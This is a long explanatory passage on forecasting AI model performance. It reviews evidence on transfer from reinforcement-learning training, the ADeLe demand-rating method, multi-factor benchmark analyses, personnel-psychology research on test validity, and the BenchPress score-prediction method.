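A task is "in distribution" for a model if it resembles what the model saw in training. Burnham quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says one of the trillion-dollar questions is how far developers can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution". Burnham doubts there is any limit in principle. But if scores rise together because developers train for every test, developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, so broad progress continues only while they can fund it.

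The spending also fits the deep view if each task teaches a model more than the task itself, as Amodei expects. Buyers seem to want such tasks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that good tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills. The founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

### How far specialised training carries over

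Researchers can test this directly by training a model in one environment and trying it in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using two small open models and five environments, including a web shop, a simulated household and a grid world. On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the other four. Training carried over very well within an environment. Practice on only the easier shopping tasks raised the same model's score on the harder ones by 60 points.

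Transfer between environments varied widely. Training on questions that require a search engine raised the larger model's web-shop score by 18 points, apparently because good search queries help with both tasks. Training in the grid world lowered that score from 29 to 10. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list.

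In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got worse results at Meta with another small model. In one series of runs, they trained it separately in four environments and tested each version in the other three, and success rates fell in all twelve cases. In another series, training on the web shop cut success at household tasks from 26% to 11%. When they added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, the figure was 18%.

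Commercial developers train on many environments at once, which should help. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained in one scaffold (the software that connects it to its tools) improved by 13.5 points there and by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others. Training in all three raised the 4.6-point gain to 20.3 points. Most of that increase probably came from training in the same scaffold in which the model was tested. But its score in the original scaffold also rose by another 2.5 points, which suggests that some of what it learned in the other scaffolds was useful more widely.

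Better evidence for the deep view comes from tests that share no tasks with the training. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), training on about 2,000 tasks with artificial databases raised scores on two separate benchmarks of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports how the benefit changes when test problems differ more from the training problems. After training on computer-generated decision problems, a model's score on the paper's scale rose by 0.56 for held-out problems of the trained kinds and by 0.63 for unfamiliar optimisation problems. It rose by only 0.24 for problems that changed the structure of the decision and 0.16 for problems that restricted how the model could explore. The model also improved by 2.8 points on an outside test of tool use.

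Transfer depends on the subject tested as well as the subject trained on. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it trained on, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it trained on those subjects. Language models are trained on a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning begins, so the reinforcement learning may have brought out an existing ability. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) had reported that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved performance on other subjects, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate worked answers, often harmed it. Existing abilities may also explain part of that improvement.

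Amodei hopes that models will apply what they learn from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found stronger transfer in the opposite direction. Training on open-ended conversation greatly improved reasoning and coding, but training on checkable problems improved conversation much less. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model find answers more efficiently while narrowing the set of problems it can solve, though longer training has widened that set in some cases.

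In these experiments, training on one task usually improved performance on others by a fraction of the gain on the trained task, and sometimes made it worse. Together, the results are hard to reconcile with either no transfer or full transfer. But most of the models were far smaller than the leading ones, and most of the training was much narrower than what the big developers do, so the fraction may be larger for their models.

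### First contact with an untrained task type

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning shapes behaviours that let a model select and combine the skills an unseen task demands. This would explain such partial transfer, because a model could do well at a new type of task if it already had all the necessary skills, as in the top row of the table above, and badly if it lacked important ones.

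The two views imply different first results on a task type that no developer has trained for. The deep view implies that capability scores will predict which models lead, while the contingent view implies that they won't, and that the first models to improve will be those whose developers start training for it. Once every developer has trained for it, both views predict the usual correlation, so a correlation calculated over a benchmark's whole history can't distinguish between them.

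First results on a new task are also easy to misread. If every model scores near zero, there is almost no variation for the capability score to predict, so a low correlation isn't evidence against a general ability. First results are most informative when some models already succeed and the task's inventors have good reason to believe that nobody had prepared for it.

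## The view that forecasts need a profile of abilities, not one number

The third view is that forecasters should work out what a new task demands and compare those demands with a model's measured strength on each. They may not need to know why scores rise together. Handling an insurance claim, for example, takes careful reading, some arithmetic, some knowledge of the law and a sense of what the customer has left out. If other tests have measured a model's strength at each of these, the forecaster doesn't need a benchmark of insurance claims.

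One number can't show whether a model has each ability a task demands. Suppose model A has a strength of 3 in reading and 3 in arithmetic, while model B has 5 in reading and 1 in arithmetic. Both average 3. A can do a task that demands level 2 in both abilities, but B can't. For a task that demands level 4 in reading and no arithmetic, the reverse is true. This example assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. When it can, psychologists who design tests call the abilities compensatory. If a task depends equally on two compensatory abilities, A and B will do equally well, and their average is enough to forecast their performance.

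Rating a new task's demands is also a way to estimate its difficulty before testing any model on it. The Epoch formula requires a value for that difficulty.

### How ADeLe rates questions and models

The most developed version of this idea is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried this method on 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared first as a preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026.

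The method starts with 18 scales that rate a question's demands, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how long a competent person would need to answer it). A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

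The levels have roughly the same meaning on every scale, so level 4 in law should be about as rare among people as level 4 in logic. A question is at level 3 if at least 95% of random groups of 1,000 people would contain someone who can answer it, and at level 4 if that takes groups of 10,000. This means about 3 people in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question, and about 3 in 10,000 can answer a level 4 question.

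Zhou and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a written description of every level, with examples, and had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales. For comparison, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed their ratings until they settled on a final set. Agreement between that set and GPT-4o's ratings was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five researchers weren't an independent panel, so a better check is whether the ratings predict anything.

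Each model then answers all the questions. To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level. They plot the share that the model gets right at each level and fit a falling S-curve to the points. The ability score is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It got 62% of the questions used for that curve right. Repeating the hardest of them 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3.

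An ability score of this kind depends only on the model's own answers, whereas the Epoch index can shift when other models are added. In a later essay, the researchers, writing as the ADeLe Team, also argue that their approach avoids a limitation of factor analysis, which finds only the abilities on which models differ. An ability that every current model has, or that every one lacks, produces no differences in scores and therefore no factor. This is a weakness for forecasting, since a new task may be hard because it requires something that all current models lack.

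The last step is to forecast whether a model will answer a question correctly. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the question demands level 4 of an ability in which it has only 2. For their main results, however, they use a more flexible method. They train a separate random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each model, which turns the 19 ratings of a question into a probability that the model will answer it correctly. This predictor learns from the model's past successes and failures and doesn't use the ability profile. Its accuracy is therefore evidence for rating the questions, and only indirectly for summarising a model in 18 ability scores.

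### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared these forecasts with two others based on a question's wording. One comes from a random forest that uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other comes from a small Llama model further trained to predict success from the full text.

They measured accuracy in two ways. The AUROC is the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual success rates. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

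| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings separate successes from failures no better than the trained Llama does, but they give more accurate probabilities. On unfamiliar tasks, they do better on both measures. A model's average accuracy, the figure people usually look up, can't separate successes from failures because it assigns the same probability to every question, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

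The decline is steepest for the models that reason at length before answering. From familiar tasks to left-out benchmarks, the AUROC falls only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the set. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. If they are right, the battery needs harder questions with every generation of models. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger than o1.

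Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B were about 88% accurate on new tasks. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, but these are for new questions from familiar tasks. On left-out tasks, the AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.84. AUROC also differs from accuracy, which is the share of forecasts that come true.

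The left-out benchmarks also resembled the ones the predictor learned from. Six of the 20 come from a single collection of tests about dates and times, so a predictor trained without one of them can still learn from the other five. All 20 consist of written questions with checkable answers, so the experiment does not test forecasts across a change as large as the one from answering questions to operating a computer.

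### How much is just difficulty

The table doesn't show whether a forecaster needs ratings for 18 kinds of demand or only a rough idea of how hard a question is. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues report that using just the six most useful ratings lowered the forecasts' scores by only 0.01 to 0.03 on average. For o1 on left-out benchmarks, the six gave an AUROC of 0.74, slightly higher than the preprint's figure for all 19. With fewer ratings, a predictor has fewer chances to learn quirks of the training questions that don't hold elsewhere.

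More surprisingly, atypicality, volume and unguessability alone were enough for fairly good forecasts. These features describe how odd a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess, rather than the kind of thinking it requires. Much of what makes success predictable may therefore be general difficulty, which a single capability score could handle if each question had a difficulty rating. Zhou and colleagues conclude instead that benchmark designers should control these features so that tests measure what they are supposed to.

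In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared more directly how well one ability and several abilities predict models' answers. They took the answers of over 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks on a public leaderboard, fitted several statistical structures and used each to predict held-out answers. A single general factor reached an AUROC of 0.90. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark reached 0.95. Six correlated factors with no general factor reached only 0.73, even though this structure fitted the correlations between answers slightly better than the single factor did. Extra dimensions can therefore improve the fit to existing data while making predictions worse.

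The rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is real, but it doesn't help forecast performance on a new task. It comes from knowing how much better or worse each model does on the particular benchmark than its general ability predicts, which nobody knows until models have taken that benchmark.

### Several demands in one benchmark

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) shows why it can be a mistake to build a profile the simpler way, by sorting benchmarks by name and averaging the reasoning tests into a reasoning score and the safety tests into a safety score. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, analysed the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Its method estimates several abilities for each model and how strongly each question depends on each ability. Ai2 didn't tell the program what any benchmark was for. Two dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

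BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, usually counts as a safety test. In one of its questions, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what to answer without relying on a stereotype about age. Across the 100 models, BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at −0.06 with safety, so a low score may reflect poor reading more than prejudice. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, mostly tracks safety, but its single score also averages in questions about copyrighted song lyrics, which track safety much less.

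The ADeLe Team also compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the demand ratings indicated, and found no overlap for nine of them. A benchmark can fail this check because its questions all require about the same level of ability. For example, a logic test whose questions are all at level 3 can't separate a model at level 4 from one at level 5.

These results give reason not to trust labels, but they don't show that ability itself has to be split. In Ai2's analysis, all six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following correlated with the same dimension, at 0.67 to 0.97. The other dimension reflects whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is more a matter of behaviour than skill. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found several skill-like factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and suggests choosing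 models by skill profile, though a few factors captured most of the structure.

In Ai2's tests, BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer a held-out question correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does about as well on every question as on the benchmark as a whole. But the plain benchmark average was slightly better at ranking the models by their performance on held-out questions.

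### More abilities need more data

ADeLe's 19 ratings have six levels each, which allows 6^19 combinations, or about 600 trillion. Zhou and colleagues had 16,108 questions in their battery. They don't need to cover every combination, since many hardly ever occur, but a new task may well have a combination far from any in the battery. They expect that wider coverage would make forecasts as good for unfamiliar tasks as for familiar ones, but this remains a hypothesis.

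Methods that infer abilities from scores alone run into the same shortage sooner. A 2026 extension of the Epoch index gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Leaving aside an allowance for guessing, its formula is

score = σ(λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ + λ₃A₃ + λ₄A₄ − D)

Each A is an ability, each λ is the benchmark's loading on that ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the terms are added, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once did not converge on a solution.

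A comparison with people prompted the extension. Most people do nearly perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. The four abilities that emerged were fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. The leading models scored above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, but still below the experts on abstract puzzles.

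Only 6% of the table contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Different sets of abilities explained the data equally well, and repeated runs of the program found different ones. The researchers therefore had to add assumptions, first requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything. The runs still disagreed. After the researchers added an expectation that each new release in a model family would improve on the last, all ten runs found the same four abilities, though four of the runs still placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently.

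Both assumptions are plausible, but the second affects the forecasts. No leading model has taken the tests that best define the question-answering ability, so their scores for that ability come from the assumption, not from test results. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. But that comparison included human scores, where a single number works worst, so it doesn't show how much the extra abilities help among models alone.

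A new benchmark also becomes harder to forecast in one respect, because it has four unknown loadings instead of one unknown slope. With this formula, forecasters can find the loadings only by testing models on the benchmark. ADeLe avoids this by deriving the demands from the question itself.

Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses model size to try to get more out of limited data. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so Kearns argues that the leading factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for size. In the thesis's "structured capabilities" model, a language model's size helps determine several abilities, which determine its scores, with some measurement error.

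Kearns tested the structured model on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. For each subtask in turn, Kearns fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and forecast the top 20%. The mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between forecast and result) was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for abilities from a principal component analysis and 3.561 for model size alone. Results on other tasks clearly contain information that size doesn't. But the gap between the two methods that use abilities could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), so the test doesn't support Kearns's claim that structured abilities generalise better. All three methods also failed badly on two subtasks, and squaring the errors gives those failures a large weight in the averages.

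The test is easier than a real forecast for a new task, because it requires the scores of many weaker models on that task. It corresponds to predicting how the next models will do on a benchmark that has already been out for some time.

### Demands that no scale covers

A rating system can only rate demands that someone thought to include. ADeLe's first version covers text alone, with no scales for vision or navigation, and only about 300 of its questions mainly test understanding of other minds. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that it predates much stronger models and agents, and they invite others to help extend it.

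For the insurance claim, the 18 existing scales could rate the reading, the arithmetic and the law, but not the task of judging whether a photograph of a dented car matches the customer's story. A forecast from those scales would treat that task as if it demanded nothing, so it would be too optimistic about any model that is bad at it. If someone added a scale for vision after seeing a model fail, the new profile would explain the failure too late to forecast it.

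The ADeLe Team think that the initial choice of scales matters little, provided that researchers fit predictions to real results and keep the scales that prove useful. That is reassuring for tasks similar to those already in the battery. But accurate predictions on those tasks can't show that the list of demands is complete, because a list that omits a demand absent from the current questions would predict results on them just as well. A stronger test would be to rate a new type of task on the existing scales, publish the expected scores, and only then test the models on it.

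## What human intelligence tests predict about unfamiliar jobs

Psychologists have run a comparable experiment on people since the first decade of the twentieth century. An applicant takes a test of general mental ability, usually a mix of verbal, numerical and reasoning questions, and months later a supervisor rates the person's work. The questions don't resemble job tasks such as fixing a radio or managing a warehouse. The correlation between score and rating, called the test's predictive validity, therefore measures how well a single score predicts performance on tasks outside the test.

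### A validity of 0.51

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research and put the validity of general mental ability at 0.51. The figure comes from Hunter's earlier analysis for the US Department of Labor, which covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 civilian jobs. Years of education had a validity of 0.10, years of experience 0.18 and handwriting analysis 0.02. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, reached 0.54, but employers can give them only to people who already know the work. For people new to a job, Schmidt and Hunter considered general mental ability the best predictor of both performance and learning.

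The 0.51 applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up more than 60% of American jobs. Validity was higher for more complex work and lower for simpler work. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, list the raw correlations from the same database, before any statistical correction:

| Jobs | Studies | Raw correlation | Schmidt and Hunter's corrected estimate |
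|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Complex technical | 17 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Medium complexity | 151 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Semi-skilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Psychologists still dispute the corrections, which nearly double the figures. But validity rises with job complexity in both columns, so that pattern doesn't depend on the corrections. It fits the idea that ability matters most in jobs where workers keep facing problems nobody has taught them to solve, although complex jobs also take more learning at the start.

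### Why psychologists stopped treating every job as a special case

Until the late 1970s, most personnel psychologists believed a test's validity was specific to each setting. A test that predicted clerks' performance in one office seemed to fail in the next, and researchers blamed differences between the jobs too subtle to detect.

Schmidt and Hunter traced most of the disagreement between studies to chance. A typical study had only 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation is 0.21 and every study has 55 people, chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of about 0.13, so one study may find a correlation of 0.4 and another none. The 201 studies of semi-skilled jobs in the table varied by about that much. Subtracting the part that chance explains leaves a standard deviation of 0.01.

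This finding led to the principle of validity generalisation, which holds that an employer can apply the average validity from many jobs to a job that nobody has studied. The principle is the closest human counterpart to the deep view of AI models, and it is based on far more data. It doesn't establish what general ability is, because Thomson's overlapping skills would produce the same result as long as new jobs use skills that the tests also sample.

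### The correction that separates 0.51 from 0.31

Researchers adjust the raw correlations for two problems. First, supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which hides part of the true relationship. Second, researchers can only measure the performance of people who have the job, and their test scores usually vary less than those of everyone who might apply. This second problem, called range restriction, also makes it hard to rank AI models of similar ability.

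Take the raw correlation of 0.26 for jobs of medium complexity. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employees would correlate at 0.60, dividing by √0.60 raises 0.26 to 0.34. Hunter estimated that employees' test scores had only 67% of the spread found in the whole workforce. The standard correction for that is

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where U is the unrestricted spread divided by the restricted one, here 1/0.67 or 1.49. It raises the correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, close to the 0.49 that Ones and Viswesvaran give for these jobs.

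Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that it is usually a mistake to correct for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among the people studied than among applicants. Their technical paper the year before left out this correction and estimated overall validity at 0.31. Their argument depends on the type of study. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those who got the job. If the firm used the test to decide whom to hire, low scorers are missing and the restriction can be severe. In a concurrent study, researchers test existing employees who were hired in some other way, so their scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do. About 80% of the studies were concurrent, but earlier analysts had corrected them by an amount calculated from predictive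 studies.

Critics replied that Sackett and colleagues had reasoned about how much range restriction to expect instead of measuring it. Ones and Viswesvaran point out that the manual for the government's test battery reports the spread of scores in every sample, and that the spread was narrow. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) describes conditions under which concurrent studies suffer substantial restriction. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) finds no compelling evidence that predictive and concurrent studies differ. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites average raw validities of 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones. If predictive studies had lost many more of their low scorers, their raw validities should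 have been lower.

Sackett and colleagues accept that concurrent studies can suffer from range restriction. They calculate that it becomes serious when a firm has hired a tenth or fewer of its applicants using a measure that correlates above 0.70 with the test. They think it implausible that the typical study met both conditions.

The narrow spread in the manual isn't conclusive, because Hunter compared employees with the whole workforce, and people who apply to be accountants differ less from one another than workers in general do. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that the scores of applicants for a particular job vary only about 10% less than national norms. Allowing for that difference in the example above gives a correlation of about 0.43, which falls between the two sides' figures.

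But applicants may have become more alike since those studies. *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that they fell steeply, even before correction. Steel and Fariborzi attribute the fall to employers filtering applicants by education, which leaves less variation in ability for a test to detect. Ability explained as much as 42.3% of the variance in performance in the historical corrected figures and as little as 2.6% in contemporary ones, equivalent to correlations of about 0.65 and 0.16. They conclude that the correction for range restriction is now minimal in about three-quarters of cases.

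*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) also reports low correlations for this century. Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Ones and Viswesvaran, responding to an earlier version of the analysis, suspected that it over-represented studies promoting newer kinds of test.

The correlation also depends on how performance is measured. Using older data, Cucina and Hayes calculated that general ability correlates at 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks but at only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, in samples of more than 3,000 people each. Sackett and colleagues had already noted that people do their best while someone watches them for a short time, whereas a year's work also depends on effort. These points are compatible, and an employer probably cares about the year's work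 as well as the skill. The dispute continues, and several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

The choice between the figures depends on the candidate population. A figure near 0.5 is defensible if candidates come from the whole workforce, but 0.3 or less seems more likely if they are the people who would realistically apply for one job today.

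### Picking the better of two candidates

Suppose an employer draws two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, the chance that this person is also the better worker is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The table gives this chance and the chance when the two scores are known to differ by two standard deviations, which is a large gap.

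| Correlation | Variance explained | Random pair | Scores two standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% | 63% |

Tossing a coin would pick the better of two workers half the time. An employer who chose by test score would make about seven fewer correct choices in a hundred if the scores' correlation with job performance were 0.3 instead of 0.5. Neither correlation reliably predicts which worker in a particular pair is better.

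Small advantages still add up over many hires. According to Schmidt and Hunter, one standard deviation of output in skilled jobs is 32% of the average. Hiring the higher scorer from each of many random pairs would therefore raise average output by about 9% if the correlation is 0.5, and by about 5% if it is 0.3. The same formula applies to AI models. The deep view implies a correlation of about 0.8 across a wide range of models, so the higher scorer would perform better in 80% of random pairs. Within the narrower band of leading models, the implied correlation is 0.44, and the higher scorer would perform better in about 65% of pairs.

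### When the rules change

Most validity studies measure people who have already learned their jobs, but general ability also predicts how well people learn them. Cucina and Hayes cite Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of 0.56 for success in training, and a similar figure of 0.55 from ten US Navy schools with 26,097 trainees. Sackett and colleagues agree that ability is the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, although they note that nobody has rechecked the training figures for overcorrection.

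The psychologist Kevin Murphy proposed in 1989 that ability matters most in what he called transition stages, when a worker is new or the main duties change, because there is no routine to follow. In maintenance stages, when the worker has mastered the main tasks, motivation and personality matter more. If Murphy is right, test scores should predict performance best when the work is least familiar. But in data from 31 occupations in the US armed forces, test scores predicted job-specific performance about equally well however long people had served.

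In *Adaptability to changing task contexts* (LePine, Colquitt and Erez, 2000), 73 undergraduates made decisions on 75 problems in a three-hour computer simulation. The rules for a correct decision changed without warning after the 25th and 50th problems. Participants with higher cognitive ability made better decisions from the start, and the effect of ability grew after the changes. Openness to experience, which had made no difference before the changes, began to help, while orderly and dutiful people did worse, which the researchers had not expected. *Team adaptation and postchange performance* (LePine, 2003), a later experiment with 73 teams, found that teams with more able members performed better after an unforeseen change, apparently because they reorganised their roles more effectively.

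Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, found a less favourable result for high scorers on another complex decision task. They separately measured four things that a single average would combine: a person's basic performance, the rate of learning before the task changed, the immediate loss when it changed, and the rate of relearning afterwards. People with higher general mental ability had a larger immediate loss in performance. Lang and Bliese found no evidence that ability affected how fast people relearned.

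High scorers can lose more than others and still be ahead, as when one person drops from 80 points to 60 and another from 50 to 45. People who had learned the old rules thoroughly may have had more to lose. Even so, the two experiments with individuals gave conflicting results on whether a surprise widens or narrows the gap. The first had 73 participants, which puts the margin of error on a correlation at about 0.2 either way, so it is not strong evidence that the gap widens. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents* (Howe, 2019) draws on research into choking, or performing worse than expected, to explain when ability might fail to help people adapt.

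These experiments also changed the rules of a task that people had just practised. That is a smaller change than moving from written questions to operating a computer, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a completely new type of task would affect the ranking.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

AI developers know the main benchmarks and train models on similar tasks, which is more preparation than most job applicants get for an employer's aptitude test. If this preparation raises some models' scores more than others without raising the underlying ability, it adds variation unrelated to later work. If that variation accounted for half the variance in scores, a correlation of 0.5 with performance would fall to 0.35. If every developer prepared its models to the same degree, scores would rise but the ranking would stay the same. Outsiders can't measure how unequal the preparation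 is, so they can't use the human figures to determine how large the correlation should be for models.

People also share the same biology and develop in much the same way. A vocabulary test can predict many other abilities partly because someone who has learned many words has used the same brain to learn many other things. Models from different developers share a broad design, but their training data and methods differ and change from year to year.

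The human samples contain tens of thousands of separate people, whereas the benchmark studies described earlier had between 29 and 1,232 models, many of them closely related. In personnel psychology, a test's failure in one office was poor evidence that the clerks there did a different kind of work, because correlations from small samples are imprecise. This problem is purely statistical, so it applies fully to models. With 50 unrelated models and a true correlation of 0.68, a study could easily find anything from 0.50 to 0.81, and the range is wider if the models are related. An unusually weak correlation between one benchmark and the others is therefore poor evidence that it measures a separate ability.

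Much of the human correlation probably comes from learning on the job. In Cucina and Hayes's calculations, general ability correlates at 0.50 with job knowledge, which workers have months or years to acquire. A model's parameters are usually fixed at release, so it can adapt only through what it reads and records during the task. A worker with a year's experience is more like a model that has had extra training for the task. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed best on how to rank models after such training. The human evidence therefore better supports forecasts of how models will rank after extra training than forecasts of their first attempts.

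The greatest difference is that models can fail at things nearly any adult can do. Almost everyone in a validity study can do the job to some extent, because firms try to hire people who can and dismiss many of those who can't. The correlations therefore describe how well people do a job, and are little evidence of whether they can do it at all. A person who passes a graduate physics exam can almost certainly count the chairs in a photograph, but the visual puzzles described earlier show that the same inference isn't safe for models. The human findings can therefore at most support a forecast of how models will rank, not of whether any of them will reach a required standard. Validity also rises with job complexity in people, but that pattern may not hold for models. Test scores may matter little in unskilled work because nearly every applicant has the abilities it needs, whereas a model may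 lack them.

Personnel research also shows that measures containing something of the job itself tend to predict performance better than general ability does. The leading measures in Sackett and colleagues' ranking are all of this kind, including structured interviews (0.42) and job knowledge tests (0.40). General ability comes fifth, or twelfth on this century's figures, and adding it to a combination of five other measures raises the combined validity only from 0.56 to 0.61. Cucina and Hayes correctly object that a job knowledge test partly measures general ability, but an employer still gets a better forecast from the knowledge test. This should hold for models too, since their results on a sample of the task reflect their particular strengths and weaknesses as well as their general level. An evaluator who can obtain even a modest sample of a new task should rely on it more than on an aggregate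 score, provided that the sample is neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models.

Even well-established estimates of how well a test predicts job performance can go out of date, and Steel and Fariborzi expect many more in their field to do so as the labour market changes. For human workers, this happened over decades of rising education, but AI developers can change how they train their models within months.

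## How well scores predict benchmarks left out of the estimate

The closest thing to a validity study for AI models is to hide some known benchmark results, predict them from the rest and measure the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) did this with recent leading models in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, to see whether developers could skip many evaluations by predicting the results from a few others. Developers now report 40 or more benchmarks with a new model, after running many of the same tests repeatedly during training. These evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take days.

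The program BenchPress predicts the missing scores in a table of AI models and benchmarks. The known scores came from AI developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. The raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. Near-duplicates were then merged, and the table was limited to models with at least 15 results and benchmarks with results for at least 8 models. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells.

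### Completing a table with two factors

BenchPress uses matrix completion, a technique from recommender systems, which guess how someone would rate a film from other people's ratings. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that each benchmark has an average score and two weights:

| Benchmark | Average | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Coding | 40 | 10 | −5 |
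| Web search | 30 | 8 | 6 |

Each model has two numbers, g for its general strength and s for its specialisation, and

predicted score = average + first weight × g + second weight × s

A new model scores 75 in mathematics, 25 points above average, so 10g + 5s = 25. It scores 45 in coding, 5 points above average, so 10g − 5s = 5. Solving the two equations gives g = 1.5 and s = 2, so the predicted web-search score is 30 + 8 × 1.5 + 6 × 2 = 54. With only the first factor, the best fit to the two known scores is still g = 1.5, and the prediction is 30 + 8 × 1.5 = 42.

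The program also estimates the weights. It starts with random weights, finds the model numbers that best fit the known scores, holds those numbers fixed while it improves the weights, and repeats the two steps. All the values in the web-search row come from the scores of other models that have taken the web-search benchmark.

BenchPress refines the two-factor method by first converting each percentage p to log(p/(100 − p)). This spreads out scores near the ends of the scale, so 50%, 90% and 99% become 0, 2.2 and 4.6. BenchPress also estimates each score from the model's average and the benchmark's average, and uses the two factors only to correct that estimate. In effect, it describes each model by three numbers, its average and its two factor values.

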